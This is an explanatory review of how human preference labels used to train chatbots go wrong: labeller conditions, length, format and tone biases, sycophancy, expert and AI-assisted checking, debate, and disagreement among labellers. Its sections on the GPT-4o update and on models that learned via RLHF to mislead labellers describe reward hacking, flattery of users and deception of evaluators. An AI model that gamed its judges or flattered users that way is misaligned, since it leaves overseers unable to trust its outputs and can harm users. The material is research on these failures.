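Workers' accounts suggest that some errors come from their working conditions. The Communications Workers of America, a US union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of the respondents who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Among all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics. Median pay was $15 an hour, and about two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks.

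The news site bianet published a more detailed account in 2026 from a communications specialist it calls Victoria. A labour broker had hired her for a project at a leading AI company. She said the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Some colleagues worried that they would lose the job over a single poor rating.

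An academic researcher who interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia wrote in The Conversation in August 2026 that Chinese platforms often paid workers only after their work had been assessed. The workers didn't know whether a person or an AI system assessed it, and they had little right to appeal. Most of them did jobs such as drawing boxes around objects in images, so their experience may differ from that of people who compare chatbot responses.

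The union campaigns for the workers it surveyed, bianet's account comes from one person, and ten interviews are too few for a general estimate. All of this testimony describes working conditions but doesn't measure how many bad labels they cause. A developer could find out by randomly assigning labellers different time limits and comparing their accuracy on gold questions (items with known answers).

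If a task that overruns earns nothing, a labeller who is stuck near the time limit has a financial incentive to guess. These guesses will fall mostly on difficult pairs, where careful judgement matters most. A labeller whose pay depends on an unknown assessor also has a reason to choose the response they expect the assessor to approve, even if they prefer the other one.

### Labellers who use chatbots

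A labeller under pressure can also paste the task into a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing answers from a language model. Among those with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience, 60% did.

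These are shares of researchers who noticed the problem, not of workers who caused it. For workers, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 result in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Both concern written answers, so the rate for preference labels could be quite different. Clicking on a response takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so workers have less reason to cheat, but they could still use a chatbot to avoid reading two long responses.

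Detecting chatbot use is difficult even when there is text to examine. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed it, 64% cited a machine-like writing style and the same share cited unusually fast work. Either sign can be wrong, because some people write formally or work quickly. Automated detectors become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text or a person and a model write it together. Only five of the 44 researchers used such tools. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

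A preference label may be a single click, which gives a detector even less to analyse. If the form asks for an explanation, a reviewer can check it for signs of machine writing. But a labeller could make the choice themselves and use a chatbot only to write the explanation, or take a chatbot's choice and explain it in their own words.

Labels might even look better when workers consult a chatbot. In *Observational Equivalence*, language models matched human coders more closely than crowdworkers did. But workers who consult the same chatbot will share its mistakes, which turns random error into systematic bias and raises agreement. The developer also pays for human judgement without getting it. This matters most on questions of taste and value, where people may differ from the model for good reasons.

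### Longer answers

Length is the most familiar of the suspected biases. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) analysed 30,847 judgements by the 227 labellers of the MultiPref dataset. Leaving out ties, they found that a response with at least one and a half times as many words as the other won about 73% of the time. One extra point of quality would give a response the same advantage in the Bradley–Terry formula.

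That figure doesn't show that length was the reason, since a longer response may also contain more useful information. Isolating length requires two responses that differ only in length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came close to this. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two versions. Because both versions had been rewritten, any side effects of rewriting should have been similar. They did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature and three people judging each pair.

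People did not generally prefer the exaggerated versions. Across the five features, the correlation between the feature and people's choices averaged −0.12, so people slightly tended to avoid the features. For a reward model, the average was +0.36. These averages don't isolate the effect of length, but language models acting as judges differed from people most on length and vagueness.

Much of the 73% in MultiPref may therefore come from what longer responses contain. The two projects used different prompts and labellers, though, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The rewriting was also imperfect. In one sample pair about exercise, the longer version added jogging, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, and a reader might have preferred it for those details.

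### Lists and bold text

In ordinary data, people choose formatted responses more often, much as they do longer ones. Ferrara and colleagues found that responses with Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text, beat plain ones about 73% of the time in MultiPref. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train reward models. When only one response in a pair had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

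Unlike the other features, formatting kept its advantage when the researchers isolated it. The models they tested chose the list version of a rewritten response 89.5% of the time, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. This implies that people also usually chose the list, probably in at least three quarters of cases. Structure was more strongly linked to people's choices in these pairs than in the ordinary data, perhaps because the responses differed in no other way.

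A preference for lists is sometimes reasonable. A list of exercise benefits, for example, is easier to scan than a paragraph. Preferring a list would be a mistake for an argument whose steps depend on each other, because a list can hide the connections between them. These experiments used short questions in English and didn't separate the two cases.

Earlier work on formatting provides less evidence about people. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested pairs of responses that were identical except for one feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, but only models judged those pairs. The human data were votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two models. The preferred responses averaged 192 words, against 160 for the others, and more often contained bold text and lists. Since the preferred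 responses tended to be both longer and more formatted, it's unclear from these votes which feature mattered.

### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of models' responses by giving the models hidden instructions to be either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the responses, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive they were. Because a change of tone might also change the number of real mistakes, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

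Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers marked more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers excluded refusals from this comparison because the instruction to be cautious had raised them from 3.5% to 24% of responses.

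Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This is weaker evidence than the error counts, because good responses may deserve to sound more confident. In a separate part of the project, factual errors lowered people's overall ratings much less than refusals did. A confident false statement could therefore go unnoticed, and might lower a response's rating only a little even if someone noticed it.

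The models are several generations old, but the experiment tested how people react to tone, which has no obvious reason to have changed as quickly. Current models make fewer crude mistakes, and labellers may rely more on tone because the remaining errors are harder to find. Expert-sounding words seem to matter less than confidence. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers did not report significantly more or fewer factual errors when the language became more complex, although they wrongly judged complex responses to be less repetitive. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people were less attracted to jargon in rewritten pairs than in ordinary data.

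### Agreement with the user

A chatbot is called sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an early study of the cause, examined Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The researchers described how the responses in each pair differed and used those differences to predict which one people had chosen. With the other features held equal, people tended to choose the response that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and this match was consistently one of the most predictive features.

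Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong or the evidence is unclear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model grade how far each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was sound. They applied this to three sets of human choices:

| Who chose | Chosen response more agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable | Gap |
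|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, in Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| People in five countries, in Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In the remaining pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. The gaps are modest and partly harmless. When users made sound factual claims, people rightly preferred the more agreeable response by about 14 points in the first two datasets.

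Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter. That conclusion seems a little too strong for Chatbot Arena. Where users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points, larger than for any kind of sound claim that the paper lists. It was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The difference between datasets may come from the task. Arena visitors ask their own questions and pick whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values.

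All three datasets contain ordinary pairs, so the more agreeable response may also have been kinder or better written. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, as they would if flattery made no difference. Language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. But the prompts were opinions written by a model, such as a suggestion that modern art is lazy, so participants were judging flattery of someone else. People may respond differently when they are the ones being flattered.

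### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI used users' feedback on replies to their own messages in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

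The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that this probably amplified the problem. Together with other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, the new reward weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

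The checks before release didn't stop the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company released the update based on these favourable results despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

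The trial with users was a weak test for this fault. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a trial that counts thumbs-ups will show the flattery as an improvement.

The episode is good evidence that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a major product, but it doesn't show how much the buttons contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. To measure the buttons' effect, the company would have to train the same update without that reward and compare the two models. The size of the effect may also be different for ordinary preference labels, because a thumbs-up is a user's rating of a single response, while those labels come from paid labellers who compare responses using written guidelines.

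### Order on screen

The evidence about the effect of order is weaker. Labellers preferred the second response slightly more often in HelpSteer2-Preference, but this may have had other causes. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment isolates the effect of position much better, but glancing along a row of stockings is a different task from reading two texts.

A researcher can measure the effect of order by showing every pair to two random groups of labellers, with A first for one group and B first for the other. If 60% choose A when it comes first and 50% choose it when it comes second, order has moved the result by 10 points. The average, 55%, is the best estimate of how many people prefer A once the effect of order is removed.

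Shuffling the order of the responses turns a labeller's bias towards one position into random error. A labeller who always clicks on the first response will then favour no particular kind of response, although their labels will still be useless. The form has to shuffle separately for each labeller, because if everyone sees a pair in the same order, they can all lean towards the same response, and a majority vote won't correct the mistake.

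### Bias or real taste?

Some of these supposed biases may reflect what people want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for reducing length bias, acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for longer ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods for completely removing the effect of length made reward models worse at predicting people's choices. On prompts where people favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

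Votes alone can't settle the question. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for a model in which labeller $k$ adds a personal bias $\theta_k$ to the score of any response with a given feature:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A + \theta_k \delta_A - r_B - \theta_k \delta_B\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the feature is length, and a developer raises the quality score $r$ of every long response by one point while lowering every labeller's bias by one point. The two changes cancel, and every predicted choice stays the same. If the longer of two otherwise equal responses wins 73% of the time, length may add one point of quality and the labellers have no bias, or length may add nothing and the labellers all have a bias of one point. More votes would make the 73% more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

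Differences between labellers can be measured from their votes if enough labellers judge the same pairs. If one labeller favours length by 1.5 points and another by 0.5, the one-point difference is the same under either explanation. It remains unclear which labeller, if either, gives length the right weight.

A developer can learn more by controlling what the extra words contain. For example, a short, correct answer about the Moon might be "As it goes round us, we see more or less of its sunlit half." One longer version adds that the cycle takes about 29.5 days. A second, equally long version only repeats the point. Labellers compare each longer version with the short one, then repeat the second comparison after learning that the longer answer adds nothing new.

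| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Labellers prefer the informative version but not the padded one | They want the information |
| They prefer the padded version, but change their minds once they know it adds nothing | They had used length as a shortcut for judging content |
| They still prefer the padded version | They like a fuller style |

Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs cover part of this test, but they included no informative version and no second judgement. Telling people before the second judgement that a response is padded also hints at the answer the researcher expects. A comparison group that judges the pair twice without the hint would show how many people change their minds anyway.

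A rater's preference for fuller answers, even a sincere one, is a bias if the developer asked which response was more accurate, because it pulls the label away from accuracy. If the developer asked which response the rater would rather receive, a label that reflects this preference is correct.

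## Judging answers beyond the labeller's knowledge

Paying attention helps only if the labeller knows enough to recognise a mistake. Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and a model responds:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year function returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4. A labeller tries 2023 and 2024, gets the right results, and approves it. But a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the function is wrong about 1900 and 2100. A labeller who doesn't know this rule has no reason to try those years.

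Training on such approvals rewards programs for looking correct. Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Fifty are correct, 20 have a hidden mistake like this one, and 30 crash when the labeller runs them. Crashes cost the model reward and hidden mistakes don't, so training might turn half of the crashing programs into programs with hidden mistakes:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
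| Correct | 50 | 50 |
| Hidden mistake | 20 | 35 |
| Crashes | 30 | 15 |
| Approved by the labeller | 70 | 85 |
| Share of wrong programs approved | 40% | 70% |

Approval has risen by 15 points, but the number of correct programs has not increased. Training could instead have turned the crashing programs into correct ones, which would have earned the same approval. The outcome depends partly on which change is easier for the model to learn.

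### The first direct test

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem.

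For the reading task, the researchers trained one model against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to build a third reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This rule correlated with human judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

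People then judged the models' answers without knowing whether each came from before or after training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
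|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first column, people ended up wrong more than half the time. Their errors there also rose more than their approval did, so they had probably begun to reject more correct answers as well as accept more wrong ones.

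People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's attempt failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which made people rely more on their own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

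### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the models in the reading task lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received none of the story. The model in training received fewer than 500 tokens of it, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, even though it can't learn to be right very often.

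They then repeated the training with a newer language model (Llama 3.1), the general reward model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the whole effect in this setting to the missing text, but their control run doesn't support that. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step may therefore have removed the original effect. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judgements. The programming result looks more reliable, because the code truncated only about 30% of the problems. However, the 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged the dense programs that people found hard to read.

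Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They said that they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model, because labellers short of time can't check a long text either, and that training software commonly cuts long inputs. The first point fairly describes some labelling, but a developer would normally let the model in training read the question's source. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can come to accept more wrong answers when training rewards persuasiveness and the model has little chance to be right, but poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

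Newer work suggests that a model can improve and learn to exploit its judge at the same time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment that trained models to debate mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the paper's own experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with stronger successors, argued in separate runs for each of two possible answers to questions about little-known technology. People were right 51.3% of the time before the argument and 48.8% after it, so one-sided advice from a capable model didn't help them find the truth. However, the model was following an instruction to persuade and hadn't learned from labellers' approval to mislead.

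### Hiring people who know the answer

A developer could give the leap-year program to a software engineer. Labour platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier now recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for AI companies, according to bianet. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions and encouraged them to check claims on the web. Labellers needed degrees and work experience for science and code prompts, and fluency for prompts in other languages. The requirements for general prompts were lower.

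Pay varies widely. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, offered experts $250 an hour to judge answers in mathematics and 30 college subjects. circe's essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a friend's mathematics work for Outlier, which was advertised at $50 an hour. Half the tasks were reviews of other people's problems at $25, and the friend earned nothing for setting a problem if the model solved it too quickly. Another listing offered $80 an hour to people with doctorates. Median pay in the union survey of data workers was $15.

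The friend's task also produced more information than a preference label does. He set a problem, marked the first line where the model's reasoning failed, and wrote the correct step. The model then tried again from there, and usually needed three or four corrections.

Specialists are useful only if the difficult prompts reach them. In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported a change in the guidelines for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, who rated responses from Google's Gemini. The contractors had been allowed to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, the new wording was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."

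Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that contractors had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. One contractor objected that skipping prompts had let them go to people who knew more. Google replied that the ratings didn't directly affect its algorithms. A rating with such a note can still help a developer judge clarity or tone, if the developer keeps the note and doesn't treat the rating as a check on facts.

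### What expertise adds

Few studies have directly measured what specialists add. Comparing the parts of HelpSteer3-Preference can't isolate this, because they differ in size and prompts as well as in who labelled them. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model only on labels from people with software experience and another only on the general labels. The first got 54.8% of the coding questions right on a test called JudgeBench, and the second got 59.5%. The scores rise in steps of 1/42, so the gap is probably two questions. The software labellers also judged comments and style, while the test counted only whether the code worked.

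Several cheaper labellers can't easily replace one expert. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 475 people from Prolific check sentences from Gemini's responses. Individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with about five and a half judgements per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. Five people who were each right 75% of the time would reach about 90% by majority if their errors were independent, so the labellers must often have made the same mistakes.

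Practice improved accuracy more. In a later round with the same pool, individual judgements were right 82.7% of the time, more often than the majority vote in the earlier round. Some weaker labellers may have dropped out, so learning may not account for the whole increase. The result still suggests that experience with the task matters, whatever degree a person holds.

A developer could measure the value of expertise by randomly assigning the same prompts to specialists and generalists, giving both groups the same instructions and time, and comparing their labels with known answers. Even experienced Python programmers accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study, though it didn't compare people of different ability.

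### Sending only the hard items to people

A developer can save expert time by letting an AI system label the items that are easy for it. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict.

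The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, well above the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human majority's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new data.

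Routing by confidence can't catch confident mistakes. The published percentages imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in the sentences no person saw. A developer would have to send people a random sample of the confident verdicts to estimate how many such errors there were. The reference answers came from careful human raters, so this experiment covers only facts that people can establish.

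### Fact checks and critiques

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They compared unassisted labellers with groups who saw different parts of its output. Showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, raised the accuracy of individual judgements from 69.3% to 73.3%. This was the only form of help that raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

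| What labellers saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

The full output helped most when it was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. People over-relied on the assistant, making mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, even when they were warned that its output could be misleading.

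When labellers had quotations to read and a majority vote decided each answer, they got 84.5% of the difficult sentences right, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Part of this increase may come from practice, because the assisted labellers came from the same pool as the unassisted ones and worked later, so some had done the task before. In the final round, the combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted labellers. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to these practised labellers, and showing them the verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate.

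OpenAI had already met a similar limit with CriticGPT, a 2024 model that wrote critiques for labellers. Jain and colleagues report that it outperformed individual people, but that people working with it didn't outperform the model alone. A critic of this kind that reports more real problems also reports more false ones. In the leap-year example, a good critic would tell the labeller to try 1900. A false alarm might be a claim that the function fails for 2000, which the labeller can disprove by running it. A false claim about an obscure legal rule would be much harder to dismiss.

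### Debate between models

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The hope is that an opponent can point out a flaw in an argument more easily than the judge can find it. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about scientific and technological developments. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

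The share of people who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Afterwards, 74.0% of judgements made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61.3% overall in a larger group that included people who later discussed the debate. A developer could use confidence to decide which labels to trust.

But 57.6% is only a little above guessing. The group also started below 50%, so some of the increase might come from people giving up a weakly held belief and guessing. The final result was about nine points higher than with one-sided advice, but judging from the percentages, the groups probably had only about 90 and 80 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

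Debate did less well in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. People who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts were no more accurate than unassisted labellers and significantly less accurate than those who saw only the evidence. They didn't over-rely on the arguments, perhaps because they ignored them. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests why results are mixed. Debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, but when they had no such advantage, it often did no better than letting the judge answer directly.

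AI judges don't solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models are no longer the strongest, but developers who use debate to supervise a stronger model will always have a judge weaker than that model.

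### Whose judgement is the label?

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain useful even when AI raters become better overall. People and AI raters make different mistakes, so combining their ratings can work better than using either alone. People are also the authority on what they value, and a future AI rater might sabotage the labels. The argument about values is strong for questions of taste, but knowing their own values doesn't help labellers decide whether a program works.

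Others worry that labellers will simply approve the assistant's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelling deliberately ambiguous material shifted towards a language model's suggestions. The paper leaves open whether experts would be less influenced. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled pairs themselves, using the human labellers' guideline and up to eight trusted examples. A mistake in the guideline or an example could then affect many of the models' labels.

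A simple calculation shows when a person still adds something. Suppose the assistant is right with probability $a$. An assisted labeller is right with probability $h_1$ when the assistant is right, and $h_0$ when it is wrong. The labeller beats the assistant if

$$a h_1 + (1-a) h_0 > a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{h_0}{1-h_1} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

With quotations to read, Jain and colleagues' labellers had an $h_1$ of 0.793 and an $h_0$ of 0.64. At those rates, they would be more accurate than any assistant that was right less than about 76% of the time. They were more accurate than the fact-checker on the difficult sentences, where it was right 60.5% of the time. To beat an assistant that was right 90% of the time, a labeller who still caught 64% of its mistakes would have to misjudge less than about 7% of its correct answers. The labellers in the experiment misjudged 21%, although they might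 do better on easier items.

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need problems whose answers they can verify but labellers can't, such as programs with hidden tests. They could randomly assign labellers to work alone or with an assistant, include the assistant's real mistakes, and report $h_0$ and $h_1$ separately. They would have to repeat the experiment with practised labellers and with each new generation of assistant. If $h_0$ falls towards zero as assistants become more convincing, labellers are passing the assistant's errors into the labels. If labellers keep catching enough errors to be more accurate than the assistant alone, their judgement still improves the labels.

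Accurate labels on a fixed set of answers wouldn't be enough, because a model in training can learn to exploit mistakes that both the labeller and the assistant miss. Researchers would also have to train models on the assisted, unassisted and AI-only labels, then compare how often their answers are correct. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with debate reduced this kind of exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback. That is encouraging for assistance in general, but it doesn't show what a human labeller would add, because the comparison was with AI feedback.

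## Disagreement that is not error

Labellers who read carefully and know the subject can still choose different responses. This can happen for at least four reasons:

| Source | Example | Why careful labellers differ | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is underspecified | A user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response describes the program in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. | Both are fair readings of "pretend" | Find out what the user meant |
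| A word in the instructions has several meanings | A user writes, "I failed my driving test again." One response lists common faults, and the other offers comfort. | "More helpful" means more informative to one labeller and more supportive to another | Define the word |
| Values or tastes differ | A user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response gives ideas, and the other refuses. | Labellers weigh caution and creative freedom differently | Keep both judgements, or say whose standard applies |
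| There is no settled preference | A user writes, "Hello." Two responses greet the user in slightly different words. | The form demands a winner and nothing much depends on it | Let labellers say that they have no preference |

All four look the same in a dataset, with some labels for A and some for B. But a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A clearer definition of "helpful" won't resolve a political disagreement, and a chatbot that adapts to each person's values can't learn anything about those values from arbitrary choices between greetings.

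### What divides labellers

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using individual labels that the datasets' first releases had left out. They counted a pair as contested if labellers preferred opposite responses and at least one labeller's preference was more than slight. Labellers rated each HelpSteer2 response from 1 to 5, so the researchers subtracted one response's rating from the other's and treated a one-point gap as a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

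The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The responses follow different valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
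| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Safety is a more common cause in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Labellers as a group tend to prefer longer responses, but length was also what they disagreed about most often.

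Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not labelling errors. They say that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of it. But they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the labellers. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so length can seem to explain a disagreement even when one labeller clicked at random. Their list of causes has no category for inattention or for having no preference. The causes were also hard to identify. When three of the researchers sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the complete set of causes, measured by kappa, was only 0.59 and 0.58.

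The number of contested pairs doesn't rule out random error either. Stiennon and colleagues' 73% agreement implied that each labeller departs from a shared judgement about 16% of the time. If four labellers did so independently, at least one would dissent on about half of all pairs. The comparison is rough because MultiPref allows ties and the rule for contested pairs leaves out those with only slight preferences, but random error could still produce a large share of the 39%.

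### How reward models treat contested pairs

The researchers then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the two datasets, starting from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average probability that the MultiPref models gave to whichever response they scored higher:

| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
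| Most labellers chose a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |

A probability of 0.663 may be sensible for a contested pair if about two thirds of people would prefer that response, but the model is about equally confident when labellers agree. Training on every label makes it less confident about all kinds of pairs, but doesn't help it distinguish contested pairs from those on which labellers agree. A developer who used small score gaps to find contested pairs would do slightly worse than guessing. Two larger reward models of the time did no better, but models that predict a spread of labels instead of a single score did better.

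A language model acting as a judge also named a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs, close to the 73.1% for pairs where labellers agreed. When only one response in a contested pair was a refusal, the model preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

This affects how developers measure progress. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their model predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots. Eight were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked the user to clarify, and the judge marked that response down in five. The judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but these cases show how a benchmark can penalise a reasonable response to an unclear request.

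### Do groups differ?

If values cause much of the disagreement, people who share values or a background should give somewhat similar labels. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people from Prolific to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline, such as a question about how to find weaknesses in an app. They also recorded the raters' 10 demographic traits and 21 psychological measures, including guiding values, moral views and empathy.

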